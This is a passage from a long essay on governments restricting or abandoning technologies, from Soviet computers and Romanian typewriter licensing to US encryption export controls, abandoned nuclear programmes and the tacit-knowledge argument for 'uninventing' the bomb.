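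Censors also blocked the first Soviet textbook on electronic computers, which Fedor Maiorov had compiled entirely from published sources. After he appealed to the Communist Party, it ruled that the book could appear only as a classified publication. Rivalry, as well as fear of spies, may have motivated some of this secrecy. The ministry building one of the two computers was competing with the Academy, which was building the other, and Gerovitch thinks the ministry may have used secrecy to hide technical details from the Academy. As late as 1955, an Academy engineer complained that his colleagues knew more about foreign research than about the ministry's.

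The Soviet government first admitted that it had high-speed digital computers in October 1955, at a conference in West Germany, and told its own newspapers later. By 1961 the Communist Party had written cybernetics into its programme, and journalists were calling computers "machines of communism". Geneticists, whose subject was still officially out of favour, used the label "cybernetic biology" as cover for their work.

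### The Soviet network that ministers blocked

Anatolii Kitov, an army engineer who ran the defence ministry's first computing centre, thought the armed forces were wasting their computers. In 1959 he wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposing a national network that would also handle civilian economic planning. His military superiors were furious, and he lost his post and his party membership. According to Peters (2009), *Why the Soviet Internet Failed*, Kitov seems to have been the first person anywhere to propose a national computer network for civilians.

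Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, took up the idea in 1962. His plan, known by its Russian initials, OGAS, would have connected a centre in Moscow to some 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. Planners would have seen almost in real time what every enterprise was making and using. When the party's leaders discussed it in October 1970, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, argued against the network, which would have come under the Central Statistical Administration and weakened his own ministry. The leaders instead approved a much smaller programme of separate local systems.

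Peters (2016) argues in *The Soviet Internet* that the leadership did not fear the network, and he blames its failure on unregulated competition between institutions. He rejects technical backwardness as an explanation because Soviet military networks worked, and he also sets aside the culture of censorship. His view fits the plan's purpose, since a network that reported on every factory to Moscow offered little to dissidents and a great deal to the central government. Some liberal economists disliked it for that reason. But much of the inside account comes from memoirs that Glushkov dictated shortly before he died in 1982, and he was bound to blame his opponents.

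Garbuzov feared losing power to another department, not to the public. The political replacement effect doesn't cover his case because Acemoglu and Robinson's ruler is a single person deciding for the whole state, whereas a minister can block a technology that would strengthen the government he serves. Of the six acts, his counts at most as ending support, since Glushkov kept his institute and nobody stopped him from studying networks.

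### Typewriters and photocopiers

Soviet officials were much more worried about photocopiers. The CIA's *Eroding the Soviet Culture* calls their arrival in the early 1960s a "nightmare for the KGB", the security police. Dissidents were already passing round banned writing in typescript, a few carbon copies at a time, and a photocopier could make hundreds. The state bought the machines and locked them up. The Christian Science Monitor's *Xerox, KGB, and other tidbits* describes a Soviet newspaper that kept six of them in a back office in 1987. Staff needed signed permission for each job, but some got in after hours and made copies for themselves.

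Typewriters were already in private hands, so the police tried to make them traceable. No two machines print exactly alike, so an investigator with a sample from each could match a leaflet to the typewriter's owner. The underground Chronicle of the Catholic Church in Lithuania printed an order telling people to send in samples with the brand and serial number, and to list broken typewriters.

Romania had the strictest rules. By 1950, an early communist decree required owners to register typewriters and copying machines with the police, according to the CIA's *Purpose of Decree of 9 July 1950 Requiring Owners of Typewriters* (1950). Nicolae Ceaușescu's government tightened the rules with a decree that took effect on 28 April 1983, according to Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*. The police could refuse a permit to anyone who posed a "danger to public order or state security", according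 to an American newspaper quoted in The Eighth Hungarian Tribe's *Typewriters Declared "Deadly Weapons"* (1983). That magazine belonged to Hungarian émigrés who hated Ceaușescu, but less hostile sources support the main points. Associated Press' *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014) reports that owners had to re-register every year and explain why they needed a typewriter. An account from the 1980s in the online archive of the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media adds that police checked whether anyone had tampered with the keys.

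Ceaușescu didn't dislike technology. Romania had been building mainframe computers under a French licence since 1970, and in the mid-1980s its factories started making small home computers copied from a British model. His police feared anonymous publishing, for which a home computer without a printer was less useful than a typewriter.

Hungary's controls on photocopiers loosened before the regime fell. When Gábor Vályi, the director of the parliamentary library, tried to get one modern photocopier for each large library, an Interior Ministry official reprimanded him, citing the risk to state security. Two years later, according to the Hungarian weekly HVG, a foundation set up by the financier George Soros was selling copiers at wholesale prices, and 113 of the 376 institutions that applied received one. A document from the last Soviet years, translated by the Wilson Center, proposed letting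 citizens copy anything that didn't break the law.

### The dictator's dilemma

Western observers thought personal computers threatened the Soviet government. In 1985 the US secretary of state, George Shultz, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that totalitarian governments faced a dilemma with the new information technologies. They could keep them out and fall further behind economically, or let them in and gradually lose control over what people knew. He thought they would have to let them in, because nobody could hold back the technology forever. In the terms of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, he was predicting that the gain from computers would be too large for any ruler to refuse, however much computers weakened him.

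The Soviet Union partly accepted computers. In September 1985 it made computing compulsory in secondary schools, although most pupils had no machine and learned to program on paper. Fear was only one reason for the shortage, since Soviet industry made few personal computers and Western governments restricted sales of advanced ones. The Los Angeles Times article *Moscow Print Shop Is Latest Beneficiary of Soviet Glasnost* quotes an American salesman who found that the Academy of Sciences always wanted the newest models, which he couldn't legally supply. During the failed coup of August 1991, users of Relcom, a small network, passed news between Soviet cities, and the plotters left it running. By then the state was collapsing for other reasons, so the Soviet case never really tested Shultz's prediction.

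In the 1990s Christopher Kedzie of the RAND Corporation popularised the name "dictator's dilemma" and compared countries' democracy ratings with how connected they were by email. Email connection predicted democracy better than income or schooling did. This is weak evidence that connection caused democracy, since free countries also had open telephone markets and more computers, and few dictatorships had connected yet. The economist Ronald Wintrobe uses the same name for a different problem, which is that a feared ruler can't find out what his subjects really think.

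The prediction has done badly since then. China had about 1.1 billion internet users at the end of 2024, and the Communist Party still rules. The government blocks many foreign sites and makes companies police their own users, but lets trade and entertainment flourish, so it never had to choose between all of the internet and none of it. In 2013 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts published a study of posts they had collected from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites before censors could remove them. They found that censors left much harsh criticism of officials online but deleted posts that might bring people together for a protest or other collective action, even when the posts supported the government.

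Shultz also assumed that the technology would help citizens more than it helped the police. A typewriter sample let Romanian officers trace a leaflet they already had, but police can use a telephone company's records to see who called whom, and when.

Part of his argument still holds, because shutting down a whole network hurts the ruler who does it. Egypt's government disconnected almost the entire country for five days from late January 2011. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated the cost at about $90 million. President Hosni Mubarak fell two weeks after the shutdown began. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued that the shutdown had spread the protests, because people who could no longer follow events from home went into the streets to find out what was happening. But governments have learned to use more limited shutdowns. The campaign group Access Now counted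 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, and most were local or brief.

### Burma, Cuba and North Korea

Burma's military government issued the *Computer Science Development Law* in 1996. It requires a ministry's permission to set up a network or to import, own or use the types of computer equipment that the ministry lists. Doing so without permission is punishable by seven to fifteen years in prison. The law also sets up a council to promote computing and says that young people should have the chance to study it.

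For years the government hardly used the law (Lwin 2008). In November 2008 a court sentenced the blogger Nay Phone Latt to twenty years and six months, partly under this law, and the next day it gave similarly harsh sentences to fourteen members of a dissident student group. Nay Phone Latt was released in an amnesty in 2012. The defendants' lawyers were surprised by the use of the law, because the regime usually relied on older ones. The government had left most unlicensed computer owners alone and kept the law for its opponents. Refusal rates for licence applications would therefore have shown little here, though they are normally a good test of a licensing system.

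Cuba went further. In December 2001, its trade ministry prohibited shops from selling computers, photocopiers and other printing equipment to private citizens and associations without special authorisation. A few months later, the government opened a large University of Information Sciences near Havana, where students could learn programming even though they couldn't legally buy a computer without that authorisation.

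Raúl Castro lifted the ban soon after he formally became president in 2008. The official memo cited an improved electricity supply, which may have been part of the reason, since the memo also allowed DVD players and other appliances. The first computers cost nearly $800, about forty times the average monthly wage, and home internet connections only became available in 2017. High prices and the lack of home internet therefore had much of the same effect as the ban.

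North Korea's leaders have praised computers but feared machines that copy documents. Kim Jong Il reportedly named people who can't use a computer as one of the three kinds of fool of the new century. *North Korea takes reassuringly hard line against... typewriters!* (McCullagh, 2002) passes on a reader's message about controls on typewriters. The message quotes a 1999 booklet of Kim's remarks on statistics, which tells workers not to discuss their work even with their wives and children. This is thin evidence, but it is consistent with the state's other controls. Ordinary users can reach only a closed national network, not the internet. In 2015 two German researchers took apart Red Star, the state's operating system for personal computers, and found that it adds a hidden mark to documents and pictures that it handles. Police can use these marks to trace a file from computer to computer,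 as Romanian officers traced a page to a typewriter.

Meanwhile, North Korea trains some of the world's most successful hackers. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

### Afghanistan's two days offline

The Taliban, who have ruled Afghanistan since 2021, came closer than any of these governments to giving up the technology. In mid-September 2025, officials in the northern province of Balkh cut off fibre-optic internet on the orders of the movement's leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada. They said they wanted to prevent immorality. Several other provinces followed.

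On 29 September all of Afghanistan went offline. NetBlocks, a monitoring group, measured connections at about one per cent of normal. Mobile phones failed too, because calls travelled over the same cables. Airlines cancelled flights from Kabul, banks couldn't process payments, and aid workers lost touch with colleagues in the east, where an earthquake had recently killed more than 2,000 people. Girls whom the Taliban had barred from secondary school lost their online lessons.

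After about 48 hours the service returned, and people celebrated in the streets. Officials never gave a clear explanation, though some blamed old cables, which doesn't fit the announcements in the provinces two weeks earlier. By several accounts, ministers in Kabul persuaded the prime minister to restore the connection, although Akhundzada in Kandahar had wanted it cut. In the following days, users found Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat restricted.

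Unusually, the 2025 shutdown cut off the government along with everyone else, including the ministries, customs posts and banks that needed the network to work. When the first Taliban government banned the internet in 2001, it reportedly kept a connection for the office of its leader, Mullah Omar, and the ban caused little disruption because hardly any Afghans were online. By 2025 a general ban was much more disruptive, and the government backed down within two days and filtered individual sites instead.

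### The National Security Agency and the cryptographers

The clearest attempt to keep people from *studying* a branch of computer science was in the United States. Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had almost no competition from universities in cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. The next year three researchers at MIT turned the idea into a practical cipher, RSA.

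In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the engineering society that was publishing encryption research. He warned that presenting the research at a conference attended by foreigners could break arms export rules, which covered encryption. The NSA said he had acted on his own. Martin Hellman of Stanford still went to the conference at Cornell that October. Stanford's lawyer was more confident of defending a professor than two students, so Hellman presented his students' papers while they stood beside him. Researchers at MIT delayed mailing their paper to the thousands of people who had requested it until that December.

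The NSA also tried to control cryptography through the patent system and research grants. In 1978 the government placed secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and on a voice scrambler by a group in Seattle. It withdrew both within months, after the inventors complained publicly. In 1980 the NSA sought to take over part of the civilian National Science Foundation's funding for Leonard Adleman, one of RSA's inventors. Adleman worried that the agency would then decide what he could publish.

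After that, the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, settled for persuasion. In 1981, a committee of the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. Davida, a committee member, dissented. Many researchers took part, the agency objected to few papers, and the field kept growing.

British codebreakers did keep the same knowledge secret. Between 1970 and 1974, three employees of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, worked out the main ideas that Diffie, Hellman and the MIT group later published. The government revealed this only in 1997. The secrecy made almost no difference outside the agency, because academics found the same mathematics within a few years.

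### Export controls and the *Bernstein* case

The American government had more success limiting how people used encryption abroad. A cipher's strength depends partly on the length of its key, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys an attacker has to try. In the 1990s American companies could usually export software with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values, while Americans at home could use 128-bit keys, which have about 300 trillion trillion times as many. In August 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit message from the Netscape browser in about eight days, using his institute's idle computers.

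Key length was a number officials could check, like the compute thresholds in some proposed AI laws, but the software was easy to move. Federal prosecutors investigated Philip Zimmermann, who had written the free encryption program PGP, for three years after copies turned up abroad. They dropped the case in 1996. Because the export rules exempted printed books, his supporters printed the code in several volumes, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

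Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules directly. Anyone could export a hash function, which condenses a message into a short fingerprint. Bernstein had written a short program, Snuffle, that turned a hash function into a cipher, showing that a few lines of code could convert a legal export into a prohibited one. When he asked the State Department in 1992 whether he could publish, officials classified even his explanatory paper as a munition.

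Bernstein sued in 1995. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that computer code is speech protected by the Constitution, and later that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on it. An appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, but withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In January 2000 the government relaxed the rules and let people post encryption code online after notifying officials. As in the *Progressive* case, the government backed down before a higher court could settle the question.

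Commerce probably mattered more than the courts. American software firms were losing foreign customers to competitors who could sell strong encryption, and online shopping needed it. France, which had required official permission for strong encryption even within its borders, also dropped its restrictions in 1999.

### Who kept the computers

| Place | What the government restricted | Act | What the state kept |
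|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1950–55 | Writing on cybernetics; access to machines | Forbidding study in part; reserving knowledge to the state | Nearly all machine time |
| Soviet Union, 1959–71 | A civilian network | Ending support | Military networks |
| Romania, 1950–89 | Typewriters and copiers | Licensing | Its own copiers and a computer industry |
| Burma, from 1996 | Computers, modems and networks | Licensing | Official machines and a computing council |
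| Cuba, 2001–08 | Sales to citizens | Forbidding use | Offices and a computing university |
| North Korea | The internet and untraceable files | Forbidding use; reserving knowledge to the state | Internet access for officials and hackers |
| Afghanistan, September 2025 | Almost all connections | Forbidding use | Almost nothing, for two days |
| United States, 1977–2000 | Cryptography papers; exports of strong ciphers | Attempts to forbid study; licensing | The NSA's own ciphers and codebreakers |

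In every case except Afghanistan, the government kept for itself what it restricted for others. This supports the idea that most of these rulers feared what citizens or foreigners would do with computers, not computing itself. The choice of cases partly explains this pattern, though. By the 1950s any state with modern weapons needed computers, so a government that wanted to restrict them could do little except restrict other people's. The sample also leaves out the many governments that let computers spread without resistance.

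No government on record has given up computing. The Khmer Rouge came closest to Butler's Erewhonians when they emptied Cambodia's cities in 1975, abolished money and closed the schools. But Cambodia had few computers, if any, and its rulers kept radios, weapons and the services of Chinese technicians. Some cautious rulers have delayed parts of the technology. Saudi Arabia kept the public off the internet until 1999 while it built a national filter, though some of its universities were already connected. Bhutan, whose king worried about the effect on its culture, held back television and the internet until the same year. Its officials already used computers and were working out how to make them print Dzongkha, the national language.

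## Why some bans last and others fail

The Taliban kept Afghanistan offline for two days, whereas the Catholic Church kept its general ban on books teaching that the earth moves for 142 years. The Taliban's leader, Akhundzada, seems to have been as determined as the cardinals were, so determination doesn't explain the difference. Six conditions explain more: rivalry between states, how easily officials can see the activity, whether it needs scarce materials or large plants, how soon it brings benefits, whether something else can do the same job, and how much of the skill people can learn only by practice.

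A ban can also remain law long after people have stopped obeying it, as the repeated decrees against the ribbon loom suggest. The more useful test of a ban is whether it kept most people in the ruler's territory from doing what it forbade.

### Rivalry between states

The historian Donald Cardwell noticed that no country has stayed at the forefront of invention for very long. The economic historian Joel Mokyr called this Cardwell's law. Mokyr (1994), in *Cardwell Law and the Political-Economy of Technological-Progress*, attributes it to groups that expect to lose from an innovation and try to use the political system to suppress it.

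People who profit from one invention often oppose the next. Mokyr (1992), in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, cites printing as an example. Scribes' guilds fought the press in the 1460s and soon lost. Printers then formed their own, far more powerful guilds, which kept printing technique almost unchanged until the Industrial Revolution. In 1772 Basel's master printers used the law to stop Wilhelm Haas from building a heavier press with metal parts.

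If the world were a single country, opponents of this kind would eventually stop invention. Where several states compete, one can adopt a technology that another rejects. In France, armourers resisted Honoré Blanc's attempts to make muskets from interchangeable parts, and in 1789 a crowd wrecked the workshop of a manufacturer interested in similar methods. The technique flourished in the United States instead, where it became known as the American system. Reason's *Creative Forces* (1993), a popular version of Mokyr's argument, contrasts Europe's rival states with the large closed empires of China, Russia and the Ottomans, which could not sustain their creativity. On this view, a single country can often suppress a technology, but worldwide suppression is rare.

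The political scientist Allan Dafoe makes a related argument about selection, which he calls military–economic adaptationism. He thinks competition limits which technologies societies can choose mainly over long periods and across many states, and that people in a single town or decade have more choice. Suppose ten kingdoms learn of the queen's explosive and nine ban it. The tenth digs more silver and can breach its neighbours' walls. After a few generations, it has conquered some of the nine, and most of the others have lifted their bans to avoid the same fate. The explosive is now in general use, although nine of the ten rulers did not want it.

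The statistical evidence broadly supports him. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that governments adopt technology faster to avoid attack or coercion, and find that adoption is faster when power is spread among competing states. This agrees with the foreign-threat result in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Weapons bans face the same pressure. More than 120 governments signed a treaty against anti-personnel landmines in 1997. In 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five countries that border Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) announced they were leaving it.

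One objection is that selection works only if losers disappear or learn, and they may do neither for a long time. Conquest has rarely wiped out a state since 1945, so a government like North Korea's can survive with an economy far behind its neighbour's. Rulers may also misread the danger. In the nineteenth century, China faced the same foreign navies as Japan but modernised much less. *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, a 2025 comparison of how the two countries responded to Western pressure, argues that states with a long history of weakness copy foreign methods quickly, while states used to dominating their region are slow to see that their own model has failed. It adds that reform requires leaders who are willing to change and an elite that holds together.

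A second objection is that rivalry may threaten long bans much more than short ones. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in a 2024 book that great powers rise by spreading new technologies through their economies over decades, not by inventing them first. Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a review of the book, applies this argument to the rivalry between the United States and China. If Ding is right, a country could pause for a year or two without losing its position, but refusing to use a technology for thirty years would weaken it greatly.

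The Basel printers are a difficult case for Mokyr's argument. Europe had dozens of competing printing cities, yet the guilds kept printing technique nearly unchanged for about three centuries. Competition between states does little to prevent this if the same interest group is strong in all of them.

### Abandoned nuclear weapons programmes

Most states that started towards a nuclear bomb do not have one today, which suggests that competition does not always favour whoever adopts a powerful weapon. Nine states have nuclear weapons, so 22 to 29 of the 31 to 38 programmes in the Verfassungsblog count, or 71 to 76 per cent, have not left their owners with a bomb. Almost all of these were abandoned, though Iran's is hard to classify.

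That share depends on what counts as a programme. Some governments only held discussions or paid for studies, and stopping at that stage is easy. South Africa went furthest, building six bombs and then dismantling them around 1990, after its border wars had wound down and as white minority rule was ending. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programmes in the 1970s, and both could rely on American help if attacked.

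These cases don't refute Dafoe, because the strongest states all kept the bomb and many of the others relied on one of them for protection. But they show that a government can respond to a dangerous rival by finding a protector. Rivalry makes a ban harder to keep when the technology is the only way to counter the threat.

### The survey of paths untaken

Maas's essay draws on a much wider collection, which he describes as a preliminary list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which need far more investigation. For each case, he estimates how strong the restraint was and how well the lesson would carry over to advanced AI.

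The physicist Edward Teller proposed a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", radioactive material meant to poison people without an explosion. American officials abandoned Project Westford, which put hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals.

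Maas thinks the true number of cases of restraint is probably higher, because people forget technologies that nobody built. In the Verfassungsblog essay, he lists political infighting, diplomatic bargaining, public pressure and worry about harm among the reasons for restraint. He concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect, but better than people at the time usually expected.

The obvious objection is that many of these projects were useless or too expensive. Communications satellites did the job of the copper needles better. The United States spent about a billion dollars on a nuclear-powered bomber and cancelled it in 1961, after missiles had made it unnecessary. Maas includes the decline of the electric car after the 1900s and attributes it to drivers who thought petrol engines more masculine, but a better explanation seems to be that batteries of the time were heavy and ran down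 quickly. He also includes a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, which Howell's village records contradict. Maas accepts that some of his cases ended because people thought the technology unworkable, costly or redundant.

It is unclear how much of the list would survive a stricter test. AI Impacts, a research group, has started on one. According to Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, the group looks for people who had a strong incentive to develop or use a technology but held back or were cautious anyway. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes only cases where people worried about harm that would not immediately affect the decision-makers, such as risks to distant strangers.

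Its most valuable case is geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles high in the atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that this could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Even small tests have met resistance, and in March 2024 Harvard University ended a balloon experiment that its researchers had planned for years. A country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with everyone else, including its rivals, so it loses little by waiting for another country to act. The estimate therefore overstates how tempted any single government has been.

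Maas thinks restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop with an uncertain result and no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public found it repellent. He thinks these features are absent or weaker in AI, and says AI also lacks many of the features that made international weapons bans possible.

### What officials can see

A ban is easier to enforce if officials can recognise a violation without searching every house. Ottoman officials could recognise Arabic type at a glance, and the police in Romania kept samples from typewriters. This is also true of international bans. Almost every government agreed to stop making chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and foam that damage the ozone layer. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, were rising although official production had ended.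 Scientists used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell.

The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, by contrast, did not stop the Soviet programme. The treaty had no inspections, and a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory, so the Soviet weapons agency Biopreparat stayed largely hidden for well over a decade.

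In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that arms control agreements are so rare because inspections can endanger states that distrust one another. Inspectors must see enough to know that the other side is complying, but what they learn may also help their own side plan an attack. If no level of inspection can verify compliance without giving away too much, the states won't agree to a ban even when both would prefer one.

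Detection is also useless if nobody will act on it. India and Pakistan announced their nuclear tests in 1998, and the sanctions that followed did not persuade either to disarm.

### Scarce materials and large plants

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, spent more than four fifths of its money on the plants that produced enriched uranium and plutonium, and about 4 per cent on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon. A government that controls these materials can therefore control who builds the bomb, even if the physics is public. This is why the US could own all fissionable material after 1946 while students learned about fission from textbooks.

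American export rules on encryption failed partly because anyone with an ordinary computer could run a strong cipher, which left nothing physical to count or seize. The Church had the same difficulty suppressing Copernicus's ideas, since an astronomer needed only a book.

A ban that relies on a difficult step in production gets weaker whenever engineers make that step easier. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium by pushing gas through porous barriers, was one of the largest buildings in the world. Modern gas centrifuges need roughly a fiftieth as much electricity for the same work, and Iran fit some of them in a hall under a mountain. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

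### Early profit

People will defend a technology that already earns them money, so a ban is easier before anyone profits from it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and no other scientist has publicly repeated the experiment. Nobody had a business that depended on editing embryos, but that may be changing, since American start-ups raised money in 2025 to work towards it.

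A ban can fail quickly when it cuts into profits. When the Taliban cut off the internet, banks, airlines and customs offices already depended on it. American software firms were losing sales when they lobbied against encryption controls.

But opponents sometimes stop or slow a profitable technology. Mokyr attributes this to how gains and losses are spread. Customers each gain a little from a better machine and seldom organise to defend it. The people it threatens may each lose their livelihood, and they are more likely to act together if they live near each other, work in an old trade and have campaigned before. Inventors built the first practical cars in Germany, but blacksmiths, horse breeders and railway investors there combined to slow the car's spread. By 1914 Germany made and owned far fewer cars than France or Britain.

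Europe's treatment of genetically modified crops is a longer-lasting example. Farmers in the Americas have made money from these crops since the late 1990s, yet farmers in the European Union grow only one modified maize, mostly in Spain. European farmers who might gain from the crops feel less strongly about them than opponents do. Mokyr counts the gig mill as another success for resistance and says officials enforced the act of Edward VI until late in the eighteenth century, but the evidence that Wiltshire clothiers used the mills makes that doubtful.

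### Substitutes

A ban is easier to accept when people can get the same result another way. The 1987 Montreal Protocol has nearly eliminated production of chlorofluorocarbons, for which chemical companies could sell replacements. European farmers can do without genetically modified crops of their own partly because they import modified soya to feed their animals, so the technology is out of sight but Europe still benefits from it.

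The Church's ban on the idea that the earth moves left astronomers two alternatives. They could use Copernicus's mathematics as a calculating device, as the corrections of 1620 allowed. They could also adopt the system of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, in which the planets circle the sun while the sun circles a motionless earth. Brahe's system predicted the planets' positions as well as Copernicus's did, so Jesuit astronomers could do good work without breaking the ban.

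A good substitute doesn't guarantee a ban. Engineers knew in the 1920s that alcohol could stop engines from knocking, but oil companies added lead to petrol instead, which was cheaper and which its makers could patent. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, Algeria, stopped in 2021. A ban can also last for a while without a good substitute. Lysenko's methods did not work, but Soviet leaders believed in them for years and suppressed genetics. A false substitute can sustain a ban until its failure becomes clear.

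### Skill and the "uninvention" of the bomb

A ban that keeps people from using a technology might also make them forget how to use it, if part of the technology is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people pass on by practice and cannot fully write down. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not explain how they do it.

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied this to the bomb. Their argument has four steps:

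1. Designing and building a nuclear weapon takes tacit skill as well as physics.
2. That skill exists only in the people who have practised it.
3. If all states stopped designing weapons and trained no successors, the skill would die with the last designers.
4. Anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to go through something like the original invention, so the bomb would, in a qualified sense, be uninvented.

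The first of three kinds of evidence was the history of Los Alamos, which MacKenzie sets out in detail in *Knowing Machines*. The basic physics of the bomb was in place by early 1943, and the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner told Edward Teller that designing it would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries, but less than three years later it had about 3,000 technical staff. The army and navy had no gun that could fire one piece of uranium into another fast enough. Reactor-made plutonium turned out to be unsuitable for any gun, so in 1944 the scientists had to learn to crush a sphere of it with explosives. This meant casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and firing many detonators at almost the same instant. The laboratory hired an entomologist because he was good at handling tiny samples.

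In interviews with nearly fifty current or retired staff of weapons laboratories, designers insisted that computer simulations did not replace human judgement. In 1995 the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and their number was falling.

The third was how long it took other countries to copy the bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper article, describes how the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

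The copying times are weaker evidence than they look. Mackenzie and Spinardi themselves say that producing plutonium in a country devastated by war took a massive effort. If making the material took most of those four years, we can infer little about design skill from the delay. The first Soviet and British bombs also worked on the first attempt, which would be surprising if the hard part were a skill that only Americans had.

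A secret experiment at the Livermore laboratory in California tested the design question more directly. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design a credible bomb from unclassified sources. By 1967 they had a plutonium design that the laboratory judged would probably work. They never had to cast an explosive or machine plutonium, so the experiment shows that outsiders can work out a design on paper, not that they can build the bomb.

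Dennis argues in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a programme without tacit knowledge fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer, but doesn't stop. When Livermore opened in 1952, its designers had access to all the written knowledge from Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed, and one didn't knock down the tower holding the device. According to news reports that Dennis cites, China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough uranium for two bombs in 1982, but this seems to have done little to speed up the Pakistani programme. Dennis thinks the need for tacit knowledge is useful mainly because it gives other governments time to notice and respond.

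Tacit skills also get built into equipment. PCR, a technique for copying DNA in a test tube, once depended on the one technician in each laboratory who had "golden hands". Later, laboratories could buy a machine that did it. Written knowledge can also reduce the need for tacit skill. In the industries where technical writing helped most, Japan's manufacturers began to catch up only after their government had translated a vast amount of it into Japanese in the late nineteenth century. Colonies without such texts did not catch up. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept much of this. MacKenzie concedes that would-be bomb makers could learn relevant skills from civilian nuclear power and other military work, and would know from earlier programmes roughly how hard the task is. He also concedes that there may be a simpler route to a crude weapon.

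American experience since then supports both sides. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied the weapons laboratories, describes them training a new generation to maintain weapons it cannot test, and the alarm that even a new glue in an old weapon causes. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that the country had lost the knowledge of how to make a classified warhead material code-named Fogbank. The factory had kept few records, and nearly everyone who knew the process had left. Engineers eventually made it again, at least a year late and at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. The United States had lost this knowledge through two decades of neglect, but a determined state with money and old samples could recover it.

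Some writers propose that states could give up their warheads and still deter one another by keeping the ability to rebuild them. *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, published in Foreign Policy In Focus, quotes a reply to this idea from a paper by Christopher Ford, an American arms control official. Ford wrote that weapons design can be "terribly hard to re-learn" after a long absence, even if, as the writer Jonathan Schell argued, nobody can erase the knowledge from the world.

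Others think forgetting matters less than the idea of uninvention suggests. Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* argues that people drop technologies that no longer serve a purpose, even if the ideas remain in libraries. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit skill as one part of a larger "unmaking", in which a country also dismantles the materials and institutions behind its weapons and changes what people think the weapons mean. This seems more realistic than relying on forgetting alone, because a country that kept its enrichment plants and its fear of a neighbour would have strong reason to relearn the lost skills.

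A ban alone can destroy skill only if it lasts longer than a working life. The Soviet ban on genetics lasted about sixteen years, and some geneticists trained before 1948 were still there to teach when it ended.

### Five bans compared

The table applies the six conditions to five bans. The American ban on private nuclear weapons work has held best and is the only one of the five with control over a scarce material. The Church had no such control, but its decree stayed formally in force longer than most, probably because it was so easy for astronomers to obey.

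| Condition | Books on the moving earth, Catholic Church, 1616 | Ribbon loom, Saxony, 1720 | Private nuclear weapons work, US, 1946 | Genetics, Soviet Union, 1948 | Exports of strong encryption, US, until 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Protestant countries printed the books | By 1765 other German states had dropped their bans | Strong, but the state built the bomb itself | Western genetics moved ahead | Foreign firms sold strong ciphers |
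| Visible to officials | Books, yes; private belief, no | Looms, yes; smuggled ribbons, no | Plants, yes; ideas, no | Teaching and laboratories, yes | Hardly at all |
| Scarce materials or large plants | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Early profit | Little | Yes | None from bombs; power companies won access in 1954 | Slow | Yes, from software and online shopping |
| Substitutes | Brahe's system; Copernicus as a calculating device | The ordinary loom, which was much slower | The government's own weapons | Lysenko's methods, which failed | 40-bit ciphers, which were easy to break |
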